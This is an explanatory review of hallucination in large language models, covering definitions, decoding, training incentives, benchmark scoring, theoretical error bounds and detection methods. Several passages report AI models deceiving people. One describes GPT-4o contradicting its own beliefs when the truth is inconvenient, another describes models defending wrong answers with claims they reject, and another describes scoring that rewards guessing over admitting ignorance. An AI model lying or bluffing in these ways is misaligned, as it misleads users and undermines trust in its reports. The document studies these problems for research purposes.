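# Hallucination in large language models: how early errors grow and how fine-tuning on unknown facts encourages fabrication

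## What counts as a hallucination, and how does a language model produce text?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It learns which words tend to follow which from a very large collection of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models with further training in answering questions. A hallucination is a plausible statement by such a model that is false or unsupported by its sources. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots in May 2025 for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT gave "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", from 2002. DeepSeek gave a different title, from Harvard in 2005, and Llama gave a third, from MIT in 2007. All three titles were wrong, as were the years, since the dissertation dates from 2001.

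Each of those answers looks like a correct one, so a reader who does not already know the truth has no cue to check it. In May 2026, for example, a federal judge in Louisiana fined a lawyer $1,000 for a brief, written with Claude, containing seven invented or misrepresented quotations from earlier rulings, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

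### False compared with what?

Judging a statement false requires something to check it against. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples that differ in what that is. In the first, a model summarises an article about a company whose revenue missed analysts' expectations, and the summary says revenue exceeded them. The article is enough to show the error. In the second, a model says Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. The user supplied no text, so the claim has to be checked against the real world, where Jon Fosse won. Researchers call a contradiction of the supplied text an intrinsic hallucination. They usually call the Nobel error an extrinsic hallucination, though the meaning of that term has shifted. In older work on summarising, it meant any addition that the source could not confirm, true or not.

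The two standards can conflict. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document stating that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. If a model reads it and answers "Paris" when the user asks where the document says the Games took place, the answer is factually correct but still a hallucination, because it contradicts the document.

Bang and colleagues would also limit the word "hallucination" to output that departs from the input or the training data. If a model's training data ended in September 2023 and it names Tokyo as the latest host of the Summer Olympics, they would call it out of date, not hallucinating. They make this distinction because declining to answer fixes a hallucination but not outdated knowledge. But outsiders can rarely inspect a model's training data, and Bang and colleagues have to use Wikipedia as a stand-in. The broader definition,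 which counts the Tokyo answer as a hallucination, doesn't require guessing what was in the training data.

Much of the literature does not distinguish hallucinations from answers like "I don't know", which are not hallucinations on any sensible reading. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought hallucination and expressed uncertainty should be kept separate, but only four had done so in their own work.

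Kim and colleagues then split the confident errors by rewording the question or changing the model's settings, without adding any hint. If any version brings out the right answer, the model had the fact but failed to use it, and they call the error a semantic illusion. The name comes from psychology, where people who know that Noah built the ark still answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took aboard. If every version draws a confident wrong answer, they call the error a confabulation. About ten rewordings give fairly stable labels. More rewordings can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, so the count of confabulations is an upper limit on how many of these facts the model lacks. The existing remedies they tested worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations.

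Hallucinating differs from lying. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and wants the listener to accept. To estimate what a model "believes", they ask it a factual question several times in neutral terms and look for a consistent answer. They then set a task that makes the truth inconvenient, such as drafting a press statement. OpenAI's GPT-4o contradicted its own neutral answer in 44.5% of cases. The dissertation titles do not seem to be lies in this sense, since there is no sign that the chatbots had the real title and withheld it. The distinction is not always clear, though, because a model will sometimes back up a wrong answer with claims that it rejects when asked about them separately, even when nobody is pressing it to deceive.

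### One token at a time

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step, it takes in the context (the user's prompt and everything it has written so far) and assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the context, and repeats the cycle until it picks a token that marks the end. Models that "reason" before answering go through the same cycle more times.

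Another question from Kalai and colleagues illustrates the loop. They asked DeepSeek-V3 to give Kalai's birthday as a day and month, but only if it knew the date. Three attempts gave 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01. All three were wrong, as his birthday is in autumn. The model could have produced the first answer as follows. This example treats each number as one token and uses invented probabilities.

| Step | Context | Some possible next tokens | Token chosen |
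|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the question | "03" 6%, "15" 5%, "01" 5%, "I" (as in "I don't know") 4% | "03" |
| 2 | the question, then "03" | "-" 99% | "-" |
| 3 | the question, then "03-" | "07" 12%, "10" 9%, "11" 8% | "07" |

Once the model has written "03" at step 1, it has almost no chance of writing "I don't know" at step 2, because hardly any text runs "03 I don't know". It can still write a correction afterwards, but it cannot remove the "03". The full answer "03-07" has a probability of 0.06 × 0.99 × 0.12, or about 0.7%, while "I don't know" has nearly 4%. The model still doesn't produce the more likely answer, because the first token of "I don't know" is less likely than "03" at step 1.

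Always taking the most probable token is called greedy decoding. The alternative is to draw a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, usually after adjusting them with a setting called temperature. At temperature *T*, the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, a temperature of 0.5 sharpens them to about 78%, 20% and 2%, and a temperature of 2 flattens them to about 47%, 33% and 19%. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) note in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* that greedy decoding is the limit at temperature 0. The three different birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave suggest that its tokens were drawn at random. Greedy decoding would in principle have returned the same date all three times, which would have looked more reliable without being more accurate.

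### What each stage of training rewards

The probabilities come from training, and the first stage, pretraining, supplies most of what a model knows. The model works through an enormous body of text, predicting each token from the ones before it, and training adjusts its internal numbers (its weights) to reduce the cross-entropy loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

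Here *x<sub>t</sub>* is the token that comes next in the text, *p* is the probability that the model gave it, and *N* is the number of tokens. The penalty for each token rises steeply as its probability falls, from 0.11 at 90% to 0.69 at 50% and 4.6 at 1%. The loss does not depend on whether the text is true, so if a false sentence is common in the training text, the model lowers its loss by predicting that sentence well. This stage produces a base model, which continues documents and has not yet learned to behave as an assistant.

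The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model trains on example answers to questions, written by people or other models, typically with the same loss applied to the tokens of the answer. This rewards the model for reproducing the example. If an example answer gives a birthday that the base model never learned, training still raises the probability of that date, and the loss does not distinguish between a fact the model is recalling and one it is seeing for the first time.

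Preference training rewards a language model for producing answers people prefer, rather than for imitating text. People compare pairs of answers, and in the classic version a second model learns to predict their choices and then scores the language model's output. This can help with truthfulness. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that it makes models repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions less often. But people who cannot check a date may well prefer an answer that includes one over an answer that leaves it out.

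Developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The model writes a whole solution, and a program scores it. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes the usual scoring for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in which any response without the correct number scores zero. Guessing therefore never scores worse than an honest "I don't know", and it scores better when the guess is right.

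### How researchers measure it

In closed-book question answering, the model gets a short factual question and no documents or search tools, so it must rely on its parametric knowledge, the facts it can produce from its own weights. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses a test of this kind, with 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software. The model is told that declining is better than giving a wrong answer. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. Another model grades the answers. It marks "24.8" as correct, "25" as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect. If the tested model replies that it is not certain, the grader marks the question as not attempted.

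What to do with that last group can decide who wins. Suppose three models face the same 100 questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score if only right answers count | Score if refusals count as correct | Wrong among attempts | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 60% | 40% | +20 |
| Model B | 50 | 10 | 40 | 50% | 90% | 17% | +40 |
| Model C | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 100% | no attempts | 0 |

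Model A wins if only right answers count, but if refusals also count as correct, the winner is Model C, which is useless. The scoring rule matters just as much with real models. On Bang and colleagues' short questions, drawn from Wikipedia, Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B declined 83% of the time and got 9% right, while GPT-4o declined 4% and got 53% right. Counting refusals as correct would put Llama at 92% and GPT-4o at 57%. When they answered, they were wrong about equally often, 48% of the time for Llama and 45% for GPT-4o.

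Jackson and colleagues' main score is right answers minus wrong answers, so an abstention counts as zero. They also report a "hallucination rate", which divides wrong answers by all the questions the model did not get right, including those it abstained on. Bang and colleagues instead divide wrong answers by the questions the model attempted. Model A's rate is 100% by the first formula and 40% by the second.

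The choice still matters for the best models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) is a harder version of the test. At the start of November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the most right answers on it, with 68%, but its net score of 46 implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54. Together with its hallucination rate of 11%, that score implies that it got roughly 59% right and 5% wrong, and declined to answer most of the rest.

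Short answers are easy to grade, but a biography or a medical explanation may mix thirty true statements with five false ones, so researchers check longer answers claim by claim. This method became standard with a 2023 metric called FActScore. In Bang and colleagues' version, a model first breaks the answer into separate claims. For example, a sentence about the flag of the Japanese Empress becomes three claims, about its chrysanthemum design, white background and square shape. A search then retrieves the five most relevant Wikipedia passages for each claim, and a model judges whether they support it. The supported-claim rate is the share of claims judged to be supported. It was 71% for GPT-4o and 38% for Mistral-Nemo, a smaller open model.

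A model can raise this rate by writing less. An answer with nine of ten claims supported scores 90%, and one with twenty-eight of forty supported scores 70%, though the longer answer contains about three times as many supported claims. Bang and colleagues therefore also measure supported claims against a target of 32, which gives the short answer 28% and the long one 88%. The method also treats claims as separate, so if one early mistake causes five more, it counts six errors without recording that the first led to the others.

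A model's ignorance partly explains these errors, and researchers have proposed several other causes. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining would produce false statements even from an error-free corpus. Zhang and colleagues use early commitment to explain why a model that gives a wrong answer then invents support for it. SFT may add a knowledge mismatch, a gap between the facts in the example answers and the facts the base model knows. This mismatch could teach the model to state things it has no basis for. Most prominent tests give no credit for declining to answer, so training for a high score also trains the model to guess.

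## Why does a model make false statements before any fine-tuning?

Some of a base model's errors come from falsehoods in its training text. Kalai and colleagues prove that even if the text contained no falsehoods, a base model fitted well to it would still make false statements, at a rate that depends on how hard it is to tell true statements from false ones.

The proof has to show that predicting text well leads to errors, because some models that predict badly never make any. A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no false statements, and neither does one that copies random passages from an error-free corpus. But both are bad at predicting new text, and pretraining optimizes for prediction.

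### From writing text to judging it

Kalai and colleagues compare writing with a simpler task called Is-It-Valid, in which a classifier labels statements as valid or invalid. Half the test statements come from the same source as the training text, so they are all true. The other half are plausible falsehoods picked at random with equal probability.

Any language model can do this task, because it assigns a probability to every statement it might write. For one person's birthday, the procedure runs as follows:

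1. Count the plausible false statements, |*E*|. There are 364 wrong dates, ignoring leap years.
2. Set a threshold of 1/|*E*|, here 1/364 or about 0.27%.
3. Label a date valid if the model's probability of writing it is above the threshold, and invalid if not.

The model's mistakes as a classifier then set a floor under its mistakes as a writer:

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

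Here err is the probability that a statement the model writes is false, err<sub>iiv</sub> is the share of test statements it mislabels, and |*V*| is the number of valid statements. The last term, *δ*, measures calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. It is the gap between the share of the model's output above the threshold and the share of the training text above it.

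Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. That is just under the threshold, so the model labels every date invalid. It therefore mislabels the true dates, which make up half the test. No date is above the threshold, so *δ* is zero. The floor on the model's error rate is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and its actual error rate, 364/365, is also 99.7%.

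The proof handles the two sides of the threshold separately. A false statement above it is a classification mistake that makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, and the model writes that statement with a probability of more than 1/|*E*|, over twice its share of the test. Below the threshold, the mistakes are true statements. Say these make up 30% of the training text. If the model is calibrated, about 30% of its output also comes from below the threshold. There are few valid statements, and each one there has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so almost all of that 30% must be false.

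Everything here depends on *δ* being small, and Kalai and colleagues derive that from the cross-entropy loss. If 40% of a model's output lay above the threshold but only 30% of the training text did, scaling those probabilities down together and the others up would lower the loss. They show that *δ* is exactly the slope of the loss as this scaling factor *s* moves away from 1:

$$\delta = \left|\frac{d}{ds}\,L(\hat{p}_s)\right|_{s=1}$$

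So training that reaches a minimum leaves *δ* near zero, provided the model is flexible enough to make such an adjustment. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 are consistent with this. On a multiple-choice test, the base model's confidence closely matched how often it was right, and the match was worse after reinforcement learning. This is only indirect support, because multiple-choice calibration is not the quantity in the theorem.

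### Facts that appear only once

A classifier does badly when the facts follow no pattern. A model can't infer a person's birthday from their name, but if it has learned the rules of arithmetic, it can tell that 572 is less than 120,523 without having read it. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) call facts like birthdays arbitrary and facts like the comparison of two numbers systematic. Their lower bound on hallucination applies only to arbitrary facts.

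"Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" gives the example of a post saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday. A model that predicts text well must assign some probability to posts like this, since people write them. But any new one it generates will almost certainly describe a lunch that never happened. A calibrated model writes about lunches missing from its training data roughly as often as people do, so its hallucination rate depends on how many of the facts people write about are missing from that data.

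Nobody can count missing facts directly, so Kalai and Vempala estimate their share from the facts that appear exactly once in the training data. They use a statistical method that I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the intuition that the more one-off items a sample contains, the more likely future samples are to contain new ones. The minimum hallucination rate is then roughly the share of once-seen facts minus the model's miscalibration.

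Kalai and colleagues extended this earlier result to include prompts and "I don't know" answers. Their singleton rate is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the total number of training examples. Suppose the data contain a million birthday statements, and 200,000 of them are about people whose birthdays appear only once. The singleton rate is 20%, so about 20% of further birthday statements from the same source would be about people missing from the data. A calibrated model has one chance in 365 of getting each of those right, so it will be wrong on about 20% × 364/365, or 19.9%, of birthday statements.

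A model could memorise the birthdays of all 200,000 people and still make these errors about others, because the 200,000 serve only to estimate how many people the data missed. The 20% is a share of statements rather than people. If the other 800,000 statements concerned only 50,000 people, four-fifths of everyone in the data would have appeared just once. The figure also assumes that users ask about people in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. The error rate would be far lower for questions about Einstein and far higher for questions about obscure people.

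The guarantee is looser than the estimate. With at least 99% probability,

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; \text{sr} \;-\; \frac{2}{\min|E|} \;-\; \frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} \;-\; \delta$$

where sr is the singleton rate, *N* is the number of training examples and min|*E*| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With a million examples and a *δ* of zero, a singleton rate of 20% guarantees an error rate of only 7.7%. With a billion, it guarantees 18.9%. Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model whose error rate on the million examples would be at most about 21%, so a much higher floor is impossible.

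This argument doesn't explain invented titles of articles and books, which are some of the best-known hallucinations. Real titles tend to appear many times, in catalogues, reference lists and authors' CVs, so Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical need for a model to invent them. The wrong titles for Kalai's dissertation may well be another exception. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one possible cause, since a model's weights have to store a great deal besides titles.

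The 2025 version also covers such cases, because anything that makes valid statements hard to classify raises the lower bound on errors. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, though the question doesn't depend on any missing fact. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out letter by letter and found the single D, which suggests that V3 was a poor model for the task. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) adds that a correct fact can be so rare, or worded so inconsistently, that a false continuation becomes more probable than the true one.

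Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the link between hallucination and facts seen only once in training. They trained bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it, on 10,000 film facts, each listing an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose in a roughly straight line from about 0% to 50%. Miscalibration rose too, so a rate of 50% does not break the bound.

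They also worsened calibration on purpose. When they repeated 5% of the training biographies ten times late in the fine-tuning of T5-Small, a small transformer (the type of neural network behind today's chatbots), the hallucination rate fell by about 40%. The model's accuracy when prompted for a fact stayed near its earlier level, though it would have kept improving with ordinary training. In two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to current chatbots, late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition cut it by 8–10%. Poor calibration therefore doesn't reliably reduce errors, even though it lowers the theoretical minimum hallucination rate.

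### Is hallucination inevitable?

A model that always says "I don't know" avoids the floor because its *δ* is large enough to cancel the first term of the bound. Suppose the training text gives a birthday 90% of the time and says "I don't know" the other 10%. The model mislabels every true birthday, and these make up 45% of the test, so the first term is twice that, or 90%. All of the model's output lies above the threshold, but only 10% of the training text does, so *δ* is also 90% and the floor disappears. A base model does not always abstain, because cross-entropy loss pushes it to abstain only as often as its training text does.

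In a talk on the work of Kalai and colleagues, Vempala said that nothing in principle prevents later training from cutting hallucination to zero. OpenAI writes in its summary of their paper that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer, but that a model can decline to answer those.

Giving up calibration does not by itself stop a model from making false statements. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, consider any model that gives some probability to statements absent from its training data, a property they call innovation. They assume that there are at most *K* true statements, that the number of unseen statements, |*U*|, is far larger, and that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Under these assumptions, the probability that an innovating model has some chance of writing a falsehood is at least 1 − *K*/|*U*|. With 1,000 facts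 and a million unseen statements, that is 99.9%. If the model spreads probability over many unseen statements, nearly all of them are false, and if it puts all of that probability on one, it has no basis for choosing a true one.

The argument is weakest in assuming that unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This fits lunches and birthdays, but a model that has learned addition can write a correct sum it has never seen. The framework also counts a statement as true only if the source of the training text might produce it, so a true sentence that could never appear in Wikipedia would count as a hallucination for a model trained on Wikipedia. Das and Srivastava's own experiment used 2,350 customer reviews and tested whether each generated text could pass as a review, which reveals little about factual errors. They suggest that feedback on a model's outputs might reduce hallucination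 without stopping innovation.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the much broader claim that no language model can be free of hallucination. Its argument, known as diagonalisation, starts from a list of every possible model in every state of training. It then defines a set of correct answers that differs from the first model's answer on one question, from the second model's on another, and so on down the list. Every model therefore gets at least one question wrong, and an extension of the argument shows that each gets infinitely many wrong.

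Infinitely many questions can still make up a tiny share of what people ask. If the first has a one-in-a-million chance of coming up and each one after it is half as likely as the last, their combined chance is only two in a million. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) uses this idea to prove that enough good data and a suitable algorithm can make hallucinations negligible, though it doesn't prove that anyone could assemble the data or run the algorithm in practice.

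The two sides also disagree about refusals. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* treats a refusal as a different kind of failure, incompleteness. Kalai and colleagues count "I don't know" as a valid response, and they describe a system that never hallucinates because it answers only from a fixed database of questions and answers and a calculator, and declines everything else. If a hallucination has to be a false or unsupported statement, this example shows that hallucination is not inevitable for every system.

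The database avoids false statements partly because it answers so few questions. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or miss part of the valid range. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies a related problem with formal languages, which are sets of strings. An algorithm sees examples from an unknown language and must generate more, but it may keep making errors at a set rate. For some collections of languages, no algorithm can do this, however high the allowed rate is. These results concern abstract strings, so they don't give an error rate for a chatbot, but they suggest that errors are harder to avoid when a model produces a wider range of output.

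### Claims a model can recognise as false

The classifier in the proof uses only the probability that a model will write a statement. A model could have a fair chance of writing a false date and still answer "no" when asked whether that date is right. Kalai and Vempala see no conflict between this and their result. They argue that even a superintelligent model would hallucinate if its goal were to predict text. Their argument accounts for a base model's false statements, but it doesn't explain why a chatbot trained to be helpful would assert something it can recognise as false.

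The theory also does not cover how one error leads to another, because it counts a biography as one error whether it contains one falsehood or ten. Kalai and colleagues argue that producing one token at a time is not a statistical cause of error, because any set of probabilities for whole documents can be rewritten as probabilities for each next token. Kalai and Vempala allow that a transformer's limited computation could still lead it to write an opening that it cannot finish truthfully.

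The bound also doesn't show whether fine-tuning increases errors. Suppose the model that gave all 365 dates the same probability is trained until it always gives one particular wrong date. Its *δ* rises to 1 and the floor drops from 99.7% to zero, even though every answer is now wrong. Training the same model to say "I don't know" would also bring the floor to zero, but it would remove the errors. Kalai and colleagues use a separate argument, about how tests score answers, to explain why fine-tuned models so often guess.

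## Can a model tell what it does not know?

A useful model declines the questions it would get wrong and answers the rest. Training can teach this only if something inside the model differs between the two kinds of question. Suppose a model can give Einstein's birthday correctly but not an obscure chemist's. The two questions are worded almost identically, so if nothing inside the model reflects which answer it has learned, training can teach it to decline birthday questions in general, or to memorise a list of names, but not to decline only when its answer would be wrong.

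Researchers look for signals of whether a model knows an answer in how much its answers vary, the probability it assigns to an answer being true, and its internal computations. They usually score a signal by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. A signal no better than chance scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

### Do repeated answers agree?

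A model should give the same answer each time if it has learned a fact, but its answers should vary if it is guessing, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes SelfCheckGPT, a well-known 2023 method that samples several responses and flags sentences on which they disagree. The SliCK categories also rely on repeated sampling to sort facts by how reliably a model produces them.

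Comparing answers word for word doesn't work, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compare meanings instead:

1. Sample several answers to the same question. They used ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a language model or a specialised program judges.
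3. Compute the entropy of the groups, which is zero if every answer falls in one group and grows as the answers spread out.

The simplest version, which *HalluScan* (2026) sets out, needs only the answers themselves:

$$H_{\text{sem}} = -\sum_{k} p_k \log p_k$$

Here *p<sub>k</sub>* is the share of answers in group *k*. Suppose a model answers each of three questions ten times and gives these answers (invented for this example).

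| Question | Ten sampled answers | Entropy of wordings | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which country's national music is fado? | Portugal, in ten different wordings | 2.30 | 0 |
| What does the cancer drug sotorasib target? | "KRAS G12C" seven times, "KRAS G12D" three times | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| When is Kalai's birthday? | ten different dates | 2.30 | 2.30 |

For sotorasib, the sum is −(0.7 × log 0.7 + 0.3 × log 0.3), or about 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61. The entropy of the wordings is the same for fado, where the model is confident, and the birthday, where it is guessing, but their semantic entropy differs.

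Grouping answers by meaning takes judgment. Llama 2 gave the launch date of BSkyB's digital service as "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others. The method treated these as different answers and wrongly flagged the model as uncertain.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models on five sets of questions. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for an entropy that ignores meaning. They also adapted semantic entropy to biographies by turning each claim into questions, having GPT-4 answer each question three more times, and checking whether the answers agreed with the claim. On 150 claims about 21 people, this method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

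The method catches only errors that vary. If all ten answers to the fado question had been "Spain", its semantic entropy would still have been zero. Farquhar and colleagues say as much, and restrict their claim to what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. (Kim and colleagues use the same word for something else, a confident error that survives every rewording.)

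### Asking the model directly

Another approach is to show the model an answer and ask whether it is right. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had models from the AI company Anthropic answer a question, then showed them the answer with two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False". P(True) is the probability that the model gives to "(A)".

P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50% when the prompt contained no worked examples. Including twenty examples improved its calibration. On short-answer questions, showing the model several of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped. When the largest model, with 52 billion weights, rated an answer above 50%, that answer was far more likely to be right than its answers in general. But models were worse at judging their own answers than those of smaller models, perhaps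 because a model is likely to rate its own mistakes as plausible.

The format of the question also mattered. The largest model was well calibrated when it chose among lettered answers, but when "none of the above" replaced the last option, its accuracy and calibration both fell, and it chose "none of the above" too rarely. A model can pick the best of four answers just by comparing them, but to reject all four it has to judge whether each one is correct, which is closer to what it must do when deciding whether to abstain.

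Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to estimate, before proposing an answer, the probability that they know it, called P(IK) for "I know". They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". The table gives the AUROC of the largest model's estimates on new questions.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and code |
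|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Story completion | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School mathematics (in neither training set) | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The estimates carried over only partly to new kinds of question and were often poorly calibrated on them. They might also reflect how hard a question is for any model rather than what this model knows. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining data. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's, which suggests that the estimates at least partly reflect what the particular model knows.

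In Farquhar and colleagues' later comparison, P(True) had an average AUROC of 0.698, well below semantic entropy. But P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so the gap may be smaller for today's models, which are far more capable than the Llama 2 generation tested.

### A signal that a name is familiar

As a model reads a prompt, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Researchers train small classifiers, called probes, on hidden states to predict, for example, whether the model's answer will be right. One such probe scored 0.687 in Farquhar and colleagues' comparison and did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset.

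In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied Google's Gemma 2 models using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few "features", each of which tends to respond to one recognisable thing. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

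Some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four categories. The best known-name feature was active on "LeBron James", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine". The best unknown-name feature was active on "Wilson Brown", an invented player, and on "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-name feature in the smallest chat model, it declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. It refused much less often when they removed the feature's influence from its weights. When they strengthened the known-name feature, the model invented an answer about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

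The features came from the base model yet controlled refusals in the chat model, so fine-tuning seems to have repurposed an existing signal. But the chat model was bad at reporting what the signal tracked. When Ferrando and colleagues asked it whether it was sure it knew an unknown name, it leaned towards "yes".

Researchers at Anthropic traced a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025 by following how features strengthen or weaken one another as the model produces a token. In a conversation with a user, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default and pushes the model to decline to answer. Features for known names and known answers suppress this group. The name Michael Jordan activates them, so Claude answers that he plays basketball. Claude doesn't recognise the name Michael Batkin, so the "can't answer" features stay active and it declines. When the researchers artificially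 strengthened the known-answer features, Claude named a seemingly random sport for Batkin.

This mechanism fails if a name is familiar but the particular fact is missing. The researchers asked Claude for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. The known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because his name was familiar, and they suppressed the refusal, so Claude guessed a plausible answer, a famous paper in his field. Weakening those features restored the refusal. A similar failure might explain the false titles for Kalai's dissertation.

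The tracing covers only part of what happens in the model. The researchers had to change the features by unusually large amounts to get these effects. Strengthening the unknown-name features was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan.

### Errors that look like knowledge

A model's associations with a familiar name can also produce the wrong answer. Texts often mention Barack Obama together with Chicago, so a model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", although he was born in Honolulu. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) used 12,293 questions to test how well internal signals detect such errors.

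For each wrong answer, researchers blocked the rest of the model's computation from accessing the name in the question and measured how far the model's predictions shifted. A shift larger than the average for right answers meant the model had relied heavily on what it associated with the name, and they called the error an associated hallucination. About 16% of Llama-3-8B's errors were of this kind. The share rose to about 29% for the most popular subjects, where 14% of all answers were associated hallucinations and 34% were other errors.

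Detectors separated right answers from associated hallucinations with an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.69, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for the other errors. Training the model to refuse also worked much less well on associated hallucinations, with a refusal rate of 33% compared with 82% for the other errors. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, and give little indication of whether what it recalls is true.

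Their sorting method makes some of this similarity inevitable, since it selects the errors that rely on the name as heavily as right answers do. But when they disturbed hidden states they had not used for sorting, associated hallucinations again behaved like right answers.

A model can also be confidently wrong about something it knows. In one test of a Mistral model, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) looked at hallucinations on questions the model could answer correctly. About 20% of these hallucinations were above the threshold for high certainty. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examined nine Qwen and Llama models. In 16% to 47% of their hallucinations, the model had given the correct answer a probability of at least 20%, and this share rose with model size. A probability of 20% may reflect a good guess more than knowledge, but these figures suggest that ignorance explains a smaller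 share of errors in larger models.

### Facts a model holds but does not produce

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured how much more a model encodes than it expresses. They define knowledge of a fact through pairs of candidate answers, one right and one wrong:

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The score can come from the probability of generating each answer, from P(True), or from a probe of the hidden states. Under this definition, a model has hidden knowledge if the probe gives a higher *K* than any score based on the model's output probabilities.

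One example is the question of which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. The candidates included two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The probability of generating each answer ranked three of the eight pairs correctly, P(True) ranked five and the probe ranked all eight.

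The test used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with 1,000 sampled answers to each. Across three models, the probe's *K* averaged 40% higher than that of the best output-based score, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

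This knowledge is hard to use. On average, the models answered 21.2% of the questions correctly with greedy decoding. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been among them.

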